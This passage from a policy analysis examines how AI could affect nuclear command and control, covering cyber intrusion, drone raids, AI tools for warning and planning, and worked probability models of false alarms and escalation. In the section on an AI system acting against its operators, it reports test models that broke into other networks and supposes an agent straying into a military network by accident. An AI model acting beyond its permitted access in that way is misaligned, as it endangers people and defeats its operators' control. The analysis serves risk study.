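None of these warnings mentions NC3, so applying them to it is extrapolation that could overstate or understate the risk. An agent that tries known weaknesses on thousands of internet-facing systems has no obvious way into an isolated network. But the people who build, supply and maintain NC3 also use ordinary networks, and modernization is adding connections. Classified networks are also large. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, said that about 600 organizations connect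 to the intelligence community's top-secret network, and warned that the actions of one autonomous system could spread across all of them (ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026)). That network is separate from the links that carry launch orders, but intelligence reports shape how officials interpret a warning of attack.

An attack is most likely to affect an alert decision through the loss of a link, which the defenders might cut themselves. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. A business can usually survive the disconnection. A nuclear command post that disconnected an infected network would lose a means of communication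 when its officers most needed to know what was happening, but staying connected would mean trusting messages that an intruder might have altered.

False reports are harder to produce. If an intruder altered one data feed, the other sensors and officers who telephone the sites could still expose the false data. To get further, the attacker would need to reach the computers that combine the data, where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose, and understand their unusual and highly classified software. AI may reduce the labor, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

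AI may increase the risk of a mistaken conclusion more than any other risk. Help Net Security reports that the current tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so defenders are more likely to notice them. ARTEX is also free to copy, and both criminals and suspected state groups use it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet. The FBI found that most attackers who used it ran Chinese language models, and attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and weak restrictions. The use of a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is responsible. During a confrontation over Taiwan, a thief looking for passwords at a defense contractor could easily be mistaken for the Chinese military.

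### Drones at bomber bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. The attack, Operation Spiderweb, hit bombers that serve in both Russia's nuclear and conventional forces. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while Reuters reported an American estimate of up to 20 hit, about ten of them destroyed. People flew the drones remotely over Russian mobile phone networks, with software that could reportedly take over if the signal failed, so the attack was only partly autonomous.

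On an ordinary day, many US bombers are parked in the open at a few well-known bases. Cheap drones could destroy aircraft that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, without a missile launch that warning satellites could detect. E-4B and E-6B command aircraft also spend time on the ground, and a raid that hit them there would damage the communications network as well as the bomber force. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on either fleet.

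If drones attacked a nuclear base, officers would hear by telephone that aircraft were burning there. The report would be true, but to decide on an alert level they would still have to judge whether the attack was a single raid, the start of a conventional war, or an attempt to weaken US nuclear forces before a larger strike. They could check whether the blasts were nuclear. According to Hays, the United States has sensors for nuclear explosions, mainly on GPS satellites, and these should show that the blasts were conventional. But he also reports that modernization of these sensors has lagged, so a system that could calm a crisis is getting less attention than the warning systems.

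The sensible response to a raid would be to get the surviving bombers into the air or move them to other airfields. Russia or China would then see nuclear-capable aircraft dispersing, as they would before an American attack. Spiderweb offers some reassurance, because Russia lost part of its nuclear bomber force to a country with American support and responded with only conventional strikes on Ukraine. However, Moscow knew who had attacked and that the attacker had no nuclear weapons. Restraint would be harder after a raid by unidentified drones during a confrontation between nuclear powers.

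### An AI system acting against its operators

An AI system could also interfere with nuclear command without being told to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under internal testing had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*). Mathew, citing incidents at three AI companies, predicted that autonomous agents might increasingly carry out large cyberattacks. These incidents show that a model can break into systems its operators never meant it to touch, but they involved corporate networks, which are much easier to reach than NC3.

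The most systematic study of whether AI could cause human extinction is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They could not show that AI could definitely cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, but they could not rule out any of these routes either. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep running without human support. Even a war that used every existing nuclear warhead would probably leave some people alive.

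Causing a false alert would be much easier than causing extinction, though, and an AI agent could do it without any hostile aim. While collecting data for an unrelated task, it might enter a military network and overload a server or change a record. It would not need to defeat the locks and codes on the weapons or survive the consequences.

An AI system that accidentally entered a nuclear command network would produce the same lost links or strange messages as a human attack, but the incident would be harder to resolve. If an American company's model had broken into a Chinese command network, Beijing would call Washington on a hotline, and Washington might truthfully deny ordering it, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the denial. This scenario is speculative, and no public source describes an AI system entering any country's NC3 by accident.

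Biddle argues that fear of rogue AI distracts from what armed forces already do with ordinary AI under human supervision. His main evidence is a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship before the error was discovered. Boarding one ship is far less serious than a nuclear alert, and Biddle's suggestion that the episode could have ended in human extinction goes well beyond the evidence. Still, the false report prompted military preparations without any hacking.

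## Where AI is used or proposed in nuclear command

US officials have said much more about where they want AI in nuclear command than about where it is already used. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of USSTRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but still needed data scientists who could work across several levels of classification. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, called AI "integral" to the mission in March 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll told an intelligence conference in August that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service.

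Military AI analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But they name the cybersecurity of NC3 as one area where nuclear work continues. That makes Jack Shanahan's view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) partly out of date. Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

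The table sorts the main tasks by their status in public sources. "In use" means a source describes a working system, "in development" means someone is building or testing one, and "proposed" means officials have only asked for or described one.

| Task | What the AI receives | What it produces | Who reads it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying launches | Infrared and radar readings | A label, often with a score | Warning crews | Rule-based tools in use; machine learning in development |
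| Combining sensor data | Reports from many sensors | One picture of the threat | NORAD and other command centers | One system in use at NORAD; a more ambitious one proposed |
| Summarizing intelligence | Reports, images, messages | Summaries and flags for unusual activity | Analysts, then commanders | In use for conventional operations; proposed for strategic warning |
| Preparing options | The president's aim, the status of forces | Draft courses of action | USSTRATCOM planners | In development |
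| Routing messages | The condition of each link | The fastest secure path | Communications staff | Proposed |
| Defending networks | Network activity | Alerts about possible intrusions | Cyber defenders | In development |
| Predicting maintenance | Fault histories | Parts likely to fail | Maintenance crews | Proposed for NC3; in use elsewhere in the military |

### Launches and sensor data

Launch detection still relies mostly on fixed rules, but developers are trying to add machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. The aim is to remove false tracks, the paths that computers assign to objects that are not missiles or not there at all. Such a filter can mistakenly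 keep a false track, which a crew may then catch, or delete a real one, which a crew would find much harder to notice because it never appears on the screen.

Combining data from different sensors is further along. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD system called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data was previously in separate systems, so no one at NORAD could see it all together.

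The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a Pentagon request to companies, describes a more ambitious system. The software would merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. It would show results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and handle bursts of data at roughly 200 times the normal rate, presumably when many things were happening at once. The output would include alerts with confidence scores, for use with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or automated workflows. The request covers missile threats in general, not only nuclear attack, but US forces rely on many of the same sensors for both.

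Merging sensor data creates a problem for dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule for confirming an attack. Suppose the software uses a satellite's report to predict where a missile should be, then treats a faint radar echo near that spot as a match. The screen would show two sensors agreeing, even though the satellite's report helped produce the radar result. An officer could discover this only by tracing each conclusion back to its raw data. The Defense Innovation Unit requires its software to record where data came from and show its reasoning, but an officer would have only a few minutes to use those records.

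Responsibility for this stage is also divided. US Space Command runs the warning sensors and the system that fuses their data, while USSTRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. In his written answers to the Senate (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), Correll supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system for the long term. More sensors should make warnings more precise, but they also give an adversary more places to insert false data, especially where a sensor was not built to nuclear standards.

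### Summaries and strike options

Intelligence staff could use AI to read far more than they can now. In August 2026 Correll said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. Mishra and Reiner write that people often use language-processing tools to search communications in the nuclear field for changes that might indicate a shift in posture or alert status, but name no American system that does this. An AI summary can invent something or leave out the sentence in which the original analyst expressed doubt, and the reader would have no reason to suspect the omission.

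USSTRATCOM is developing decision-support tools, which Cotton described in 2024 as "human-led". In a talk quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton said that if a president asks for something the prepared plans don't contain, the commander may now have to promise an answer in a couple of hours. He wanted to reduce that to a couple of minutes. He also said that USSTRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which runs the nuclear war itself, and that the gains would come from tasks such as tracking the status of US forces.

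A president cannot use a strike option that takes two hours to plan when missiles are already in flight. Faster planning could let the president choose an option that is smaller or better suited to the situation than the prepared plans. But planners and lawyers normally have a long time to examine a strike option. A draft assembled in minutes could rely on an outdated report of which submarine is in range, or omit an alternative that the software ranked too low to show. If the draft looks as finished as the prepared plans, the president may not know how little it has been checked.

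### Messages, networks and repairs

Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed in 2025 that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. According to TWZ, he reasoned that signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and no human operator could tell which. This could help with conference calls and large data transfers, but it would help less with a launch order, which is so short that the command center already sends it by several routes at once. Software that picked a single route would remove that redundancy, and if an intruder had falsified its data about which links were safe, it might pick the worst one.

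Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, because if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to know whether the AI's output was right. But an operator who can't judge a hundred signal paths unaided can check the software's choice only by also sending the message another way.

The best evidence of current nuclear work is in network defense. Cotton testified about a pilot program, ordered by Congress and led by USSTRATCOM, to monitor NC3 systems for attempted intrusions. He also called for "tailored incorporation" of machine learning in this field. Correll told the Senate in 2025 that NC3 cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" over two years. For military networks in general, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Katherine Sutton (2026), wants to move from human speed to machine speed, because operators can spend hours or days working out what one alert means. Software that isolates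 a suspicious machine by mistake causes an inconvenience on an office network, but on NC3 it could cut a link that commanders need in a crisis.

Maintenance is the least dangerous use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, speaking at the same event as Neuman, suggested that AI could analyze past faults to predict which equipment would need attention. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the uses that nuclear-armed states have already adopted, but again name no US example. A wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, and crews usually have days to discover the mistake. Shanahan also sees clear value and little risk in using AI behind the scenes for weapon design, safety and security.

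### The case for AI in warning

The argument for using AI in warning systems is that officers have only a few minutes to assess a possible attack, the volume of data is growing, and some of the worst false alarms came from machine faults that crews could not see. It does not require software that judges better than an experienced officer. Agahi suggests that AI could monitor the sensors' own readings for patterns that indicate a fault.

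AI might have helped with some of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A model trained on thousands of objects in low orbit might have recognized the rocket body that probably caused the Mount Hebo alarm. In the Kurile Islands case, a better early estimate of where a real Soviet missile would land could have avoided a threat assessment conference. In June 1980, software that monitored the whole network might have detected within seconds that the missile counts did not come from any sensor, before SAC sent its crews to their bombers.

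NORAD fixed the 1980 problem with error checks and an extra display, not with machine learning. AI should therefore be compared with good conventional software rather than with the system that failed. Its advantage over such software is probably greatest for ambiguous physical events, like the one at Mount Hebo, that engineers find hard to capture in rules.

The largest gain in time would come from detecting signs of a possible attack earlier. A sign of unusual activity three days ahead would give leaders time to question the evidence, contact the other government and move bombers without haste. Faster processing would save little time, even if a computer answered in two seconds instead of ten, because people spend much of the three minutes or so before NORAD reports its confidence comparing displays and telephoning sensor sites. A tool that showed them why a warning was false could prevent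 an unnecessary call to the president.

Shanahan accepts that AI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable through better warning, more consistent tracking and stronger verification of arms agreements. He objects mainly to uses that greatly speed up nuclear decisions or reduce the human role in them, where he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits.

### Why warning is hard for machine learning

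A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to find. Warning satellites have observed many missile tests and space launches, so developers have real data on what a rocket looks like, but none on a nuclear attack against the United States. They can simulate an attack, but a simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

The same shortage limits testing. If a classifier correctly identifies all of n independent test launches, testers can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 200 launches therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 launches without a miss, and the result would still apply only to launches like those in the test.

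The new weapons on Correll's list of threats include hypersonic gliders, which can maneuver on the way to a target, and weapons that pass through orbit. A model trained on ordinary ballistic missiles might miss such a weapon or predict the wrong target for it. The Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges that the threat models in existing tools are hard to keep current, and it wants software that updates its models of weapon performance in real time. That would help with new missiles, but it would make certification much harder, because the version running during a crisis would differ from the version engineers had tested.

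The scores can also mislead. A score of 0.97 is well calibrated if the software correctly identifies about 97 of every 100 events that receive it. Developers can check this for launches, which happen regularly, but not for attacks. A classifier can give high scores to unfamiliar inputs, so the score may be least reliable during a possible attack, when an officer most wants to rely on it.

Language models can fabricate text. Shanahan considered the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the false report in 2026 about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship shows that a military staff can still miss fabricated text.

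An adversary can also cause these errors deliberately. It could use decoys that look like missiles to a sensor, alter data on its way to the model, or plant false reports for the model to summarize. Input changes too small for a person to notice can sometimes completely change a classifier's answer. An attacker might want to hide a real launch, or a third party might want to fake one. Models that keep learning from incoming data are especially vulnerable because, long before a crisis, an adversary could influence what they treat as normal. Mishra and Reiner list resistance to such manipulation among the technical problems that remain difficult.

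### The route through conventional systems

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of any nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more intelligence and conventional systems feed into them. Shanahan mainly warns that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders receive, and that they may not know AI helped produce it.

In a hypothetical case, image-recognition software labels some trucks at a Chinese base as missile launchers. An analyst uses a language model to summarize a week of such reports, and the summary includes the phrase "unusual launcher activity". In a briefing for senior officials, this becomes a judgment that China is raising its readiness. If each of these three steps is right 90 percent of the time and nobody catches the errors, that judgment has only about a 73 percent chance of being sound, but officials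 see a single confident sentence. An official who has read it will be more likely to believe a missile warning the next day, and may already have recommended a higher alert level.

The conventional systems are in wide use. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces used AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi connects this with the strike on a school in Minab on February 28, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, and treats it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The use of AI in the campaign does not establish that software chose the school, but faster targeting leaves less time to discover that a building's listed use is wrong, whether a person or software made the original mistake. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that military leaders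 credit Project Maven, which uses AI to interpret drone and satellite footage, with much faster targeting, but that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

AI could also enter nuclear command through missile defense, because a defense system that reported an incoming missile would influence officers even if it had no formal place in the nuclear warning process. The Space Force's acquisition arm, Space Systems Command, says tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated" with AI to counter faster and more maneuverable missiles, and plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors by 2028. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI company Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, for related work.

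Adversaries can also reach leaders directly. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026) reports that Correll has warned of deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns meant to narrow leaders' political choices. It also reports his warning that AI can speed up cyberattacks and targeting, which leaves less time for decisions and raises the risk of escalation. A forged video of a foreign leader announcing a mobilization could affect a decision without entering any military network, if it went undetected for long enough.

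### Left of launch

"Left of launch" means stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers. The phrase comes from a timeline in which events before the launch appear on the left. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy, and reports that the United States used such methods against North Korean missile tests. In 2019, a Trump administration review counted attacks on launchers as part of missile defense, along with interceptors and passive protection. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

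AI is relevant to attacking missiles before launch because such an attack requires finding the missile and judging what its owner intends. The New Republic focuses on Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate, leaving about 19 wrong predictions a day. That rate is a poor guide to how well the software would work for nuclear warning, because predicting that a quiet border will stay quiet is much easier than predicting a launch.

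The same kind of software could prevent a crisis. Rhombus officials say theirs helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that Pakistan was not making nuclear preparations at its bases, though activity there could have been mistaken for them. This is the company's own account, but the benefit it describes is real, since a clearer view of an adversary's bases can help rule out such preparations.

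The New Republic argues that AI will make preemptive strikes on nuclear forces more tempting. The contracts and official statements it cites show interest in predicting launches, but they fall well short of showing that the United States would attack Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons based on a prediction. The more immediate danger may be how those countries react. Shanahan says a world in which AI can reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines would be especially destabilizing, because a country that fears losing the forces it needs for retaliation has more reason to use them early. It could also move its missiles out of their bases at the first sign of tension. American software that looks for signs of an attack would then flag the movement, even though the country moved the missiles to avoid being attacked.

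## How the alert level changes the effect of an AI error

The same false reading from an AI tool could be ignored at DEFCON 5 and believed at DEFCON 2, mainly because an attack already seems more likely at the higher alert level before the reading arrives. The worked examples use basic probability to show how much this matters. Their numbers are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown.

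### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

How far an officer should believe a warning depends on three quantities. The prior probability, p, is the chance of an attack in a given hour, judged before any alarm. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an attack would set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance of an alarm in an hour with no attack. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them into P, the probability that an alarm is real:

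P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction is the chance of a true alarm, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

Suppose that, in both calm and crisis, a warning system has a 99 percent chance of detecting an attack and a 0.01 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour, which means about one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack in a calm hour is one in ten million, ten million such hours would contain on average one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 per hour in a severe crisis, 10,000 such hours would contain on average ten attacks and one false alarm, so an alarm would have about a 91 percent chance of being real.

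| Chance of attack in a given hour (p) | Chance of attack over 13 days | Probability that an alarm is real (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 27% | 91% |

The last row describes a crisis with roughly a one-in-four chance of nuclear attack in 13 days. For a milder crisis, the 50 percent in the row above may be a better guide.

An officer is right to trust an alarm more in a crisis. But in the worst case, one in 11 alarms would still be false, and people would have much less reason to doubt a false alarm than in calm times.

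An AI error can also have this effect without affecting the warning system. Suppose p is really 0.00001, but an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly persuades officials that it is 0.001. If an alarm follows, they will think it is 91 percent likely to be real when the correct figure is 9 percent. The summary can cause this mistake by making an attack seem more likely than it is, even if it doesn't mention missiles in flight.

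The calculations so far use the same f in calm and crisis, which is probably too optimistic. An American general and a Russian general argue in an article quoted by Common Dreams (2015) that human and technical errors become more likely when tension is high and time is short. AI has an additional problem, since a tool trained mostly on peacetime data would have to interpret dispersing missiles, jammed signals and unusual flights all at once. If f rose tenfold in the severe crisis, P would fall from 91 to about 50 percent, but officers would know this only if someone had measured f under crisis conditions.

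### One AI tool behind two sensors

Dual phenomenology, the rule that an alarm requires two sensors, can reduce false alarms. For example, if each sensor gives a false reading in 1 percent of hours and their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given hour is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Checking one sensor against another helps catch errors only if the sensors' errors are independent. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) says the likely uses of AI include vetting possible launches before leaders hear of them and combining several sensors into one real-time picture. A single tool that did both jobs could misread heat and radar data for the same reason. This would be a common-cause error, in which one fault makes supposedly independent sources wrong together.

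Let c be the chance of a shared error in a given hour. Each sensor still errs 1 percent of the time overall, so its chance of erring when there is no shared error is q = (0.01 − c)/(1 − c). The false-alarm rate becomes f = c + (1 − c)q². If a tenth of each sensor's errors are shared, c is 0.001 and f is about 0.0011, 11 times the original rate. In the severe crisis, P falls to about 48 percent, but staff who think the sensors are independent will still put it at 91 percent.

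| Share of each sensor's errors that are common to both | False-alarm rate (f) | P in the severe crisis | What staff believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 83% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 16% | 91% |
| All | 0.0100 | 9% | 91% |

Halving each sensor's total error rate would raise P only from 48 to 49 percent if the shared errors stayed at 0.001. The tool could still be an improvement overall if it greatly reduced the separate errors and caused shared errors less than once in 10,000 hours.

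One weakness of this example is that staff would soon realize something was wrong with the tool, because a rate of 0.0011 an hour would give them nine or ten false alarms a year instead of one. The shared errors most likely to escape notice are therefore those that appear only in a crisis, when the tool receives data unlike anything it processed in peacetime. Staff would also have had little time to find the faults in a newly installed tool. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, describes workshops whose participants similarly agreed that the riskiest period would come immediately after AI made a new capability possible.

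### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting is easiest to see in odds. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 mean one hour with an attack for every 1,000 hours without one. An officer updates the odds by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if an attack were happening than if one were not. If a sensor reports 99 percent of attacks and gives a false reading in 1 percent of other hours, an attack report from it multiplies the odds by about 100.

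Suppose an AI tool produces a report that multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 100, from 1:1,000 to 1:10, or a probability of about 9 percent. That is far too low for a launch but high enough to justify raising the alert level. Now suppose an officer coming on shift sees the raised alert and treats it as separate evidence that multiplies the odds by another 100. The estimate rises to 10:1, or about 91 percent, even though the alert adds no new information, because the AI report was the only reason for it.

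Software could make the same mistake. If a second tool takes the alert level, or intelligence reports that mention it, as input, it may raise its estimate of the threat. Its output could then lead a commander to raise the alert again. Shanahan warns that unnoticed errors could produce "tightly coupled feedback loops" under the stress of a crisis. Public sources do not describe such a loop in a nuclear command.

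Even without AI, Cold War procedures could make a sensor error more dangerous when tension was high. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD assessed attacks. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning how likely intelligence agencies thought an attack was. Positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. High tension and one false sensor report could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

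In the example above, the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 already include the tension of a severe crisis. One sensor report raises them to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent, yet that rule would have allowed NORAD to report high confidence. Intelligence should affect the assessment, but only once, in the prior. It also cannot replace a second sensor if it is partly based on the first sensor's data, or if the same AI tool produced both the intelligence and the sensor report.

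According to Blair, NORAD also worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor outage, enough to justify treating an outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. In such a crisis, a software fault that blinded a satellite might have had the same effect as a report of missiles. It is not publicly known whether any of these rules remain in current procedures.

An adversary's response to an American alert is another source of double counting. Suppose the United States disperses its bombers, Russia moves its mobile missiles in response, and American software flags the movement. If Russia would move them 95 percent of the time when preparing an attack and 80 percent of the time when only reacting to the alert, the movement multiplies the odds that Russia is preparing an attack by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A tool trained on data from quiet years, when such movements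 were rare, might multiply those odds by 100.

### Two sides reacting to each other

Each side can keep treating the other's precautions as a reason to take more of its own. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use "inadvertent escalation" to mean an intentional act that a state doesn't know crosses an adversary's red line. Dispersing bombers to help them survive an attack could cross such a line if it looked like preparation for a strike.

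In a simple model, an AI error makes the United States raise its readiness by one unit. Russia then raises its own readiness by a fraction k of that amount, and the United States responds to Russia's rise by the same fraction, adding k². If the two countries keep responding this way, the total American rise is 1 + k² + k⁴ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − k²).

- At k = 0.5, the original rise grows to 1.3 times its size.
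- At k = 0.9, it grows to 5.3 times its size.
- At k = 1 or more, it keeps growing until something outside the model stops it, such as a political decision or the lack of any more forces to ready.

One country can slow the cycle considerably without the other's agreement. If Russia still answered each US rise with one 0.9 times as large, but the United States answered only half of each Russian rise, the multiplier would fall from 5.3 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

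A third nuclear power makes the cycle faster. If Russia and China both responded to the United States but not to each other, the American multiplier would be 1/(1 − 2k²). At k = 0.7, the American rise would grow to 50 times its original size, compared with about twice for two countries. Real forces would reach full readiness long before that, but the comparison shows how moderate reactions could lead to a runaway alert.

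Past crises suggest that k has usually been well below 1. The Soviet Union raised its readiness less than the United States did in 1962 and did not respond to the US alert in 1973. This is reassuring, but there have been few such crises, and none involved the kind of AI tools discussed here or a Chinese force able to launch on warning.

### Russian and Chinese warning systems

US officials have usually played down launch on warning and emphasized retaliation after an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly said it would wait until after an attack to retaliate. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together and stop practicing it in exercises.

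Geist and Lohn see Russia shifting toward launching during an attack. Around 2000, Russian leaders expected mobile missiles to survive a first strike, so they planned to give up their large silo-based ones. They now worry that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and they are investing in silos again. The new Sarmat missile would be unlikely to survive in its silo without active defenses, which gives Russian leaders a "use or lose" problem like the American one.

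Russia may also have incomplete warning of an attack. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russia's strategic defenses, lists four satellites that might have been working in January 2026. Four are thought to be enough to cover all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Russia's network of ground radars is much more complete, but radars detect missiles later than satellites do.

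Barrett and colleagues report that Russian procedures appear to allow a missile attack signal based on radar alone, though possibly with stricter criteria and a longer tracking time. In a crisis, satellites might not provide the independent confirmation they would in calmer times. Russian doctrine may also allow leaders to consider a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of Russia's warning or command system.

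Satellites are an especially dangerous source of misunderstanding. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026) finds that Moscow views destroying American satellites as part of the opening salvo in a nuclear conflict with the United States. If an American warning satellite failed during a confrontation with Russia, US officers would therefore have good reason to suspect an attack. If an AI tool then wrongly attributed the failure to a Russian weapon, they would already find that explanation plausible.

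China is moving toward faster warning and launch. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward what it calls early warning counterstrike, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. That posture is similar to launch on warning.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon found that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes. That is close to the American system's pace on Blair's timeline. China also fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and it has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. The Heritage Foundation cites the Pentagon's judgment that China launched two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025, both likely to carry infrared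 sensors.

In 2026 General Adams of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that China was keeping nuclear missiles at higher readiness than in the past (The Washington Times, 2026). These are all American assessments of a secretive rival, and being able to launch on warning does not mean China has decided to do so. But a Chinese force that can launch in minutes leaves less time to discover a false alarm, and China has little experience of operating such a force in a crisis. Hays adds that China never joined the arms control agreements that many analysts credit with stabilizing relations between Washington and Moscow.

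### Would faster AI analysis raise k?

AI could raise k by detecting more movements for a government to react to. Software that watches every missile base may report dozens of small changes that analysts would once have missed or found days later. If officials respond to each one as they would have to the rare movements they used to hear about, k will rise.

Better analysis could also lower k by showing why the other side moved. An official who can see that Russian bombers have left a base to escape a storm has no reason to respond. Geist and Lohn argue more broadly that more accurate intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret and could reassure both sides, but only if both had similar tools, neither wanted to attack, and officials' confidence in the tools was justified.

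Even if k stays the same, faster exchanges give leaders less time to recognize the pattern and telephone each other. At k = 0.9, three full exchanges are enough to triple the original American rise. That takes three days if each exchange lasts a day, but only 18 hours if AI reduces an exchange to six hours.

Fear of American AI may matter more than any of this. Geist and Lohn write that Russia and China both appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Since they can't test an American tool for finding missiles, it could frighten them even if it doesn't work well, and that fear would raise k in a crisis.

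RAND's technical modeling suggests that finding the missiles would not be enough, because even with perfect information, a mobile launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight. Covering one launcher would take three of the 475-kiloton warheads carried by Trident submarine missiles if they took ten minutes to arrive, or one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. The threat therefore depends heavily on where US forces are, and moving such weapons close to Russia or China during a crisis could provoke a strong reaction regardless of the AI's capabilities.

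Fear can also change how a country uses AI. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to be more willing to accept risky automation if they doubt their ability to retaliate. Saltini warns that one country's use of AI could lead others to copy it, develop ways to deceive it or change their military doctrines.

AI seems more likely to raise k than to lower it in the near term, because officials need good reason to trust the tools before they are calmed by them, while suspicion is enough to make them afraid. This conclusion is an inference from doctrine and official assessments, since nobody has observed two nuclear powers using such tools against each other in a serious crisis.

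The United States could reduce k on the Russian side without changing any software. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett examines how misreading an exercise, the weather or a malfunction could start a US-Russian nuclear war. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) includes the recommendation that Washington consider visible but reasonable changes to its forces to make them less threatening to Russia's ability to retaliate.

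### What a higher alert makes safer

High alert also reduces the danger of an AI error in some ways. Commanders bring in more people, including battle staffs who can compare displays, call sensor sites and question a tool's output. If these people stopped nine out of ten false alarms before anyone called the president, f would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

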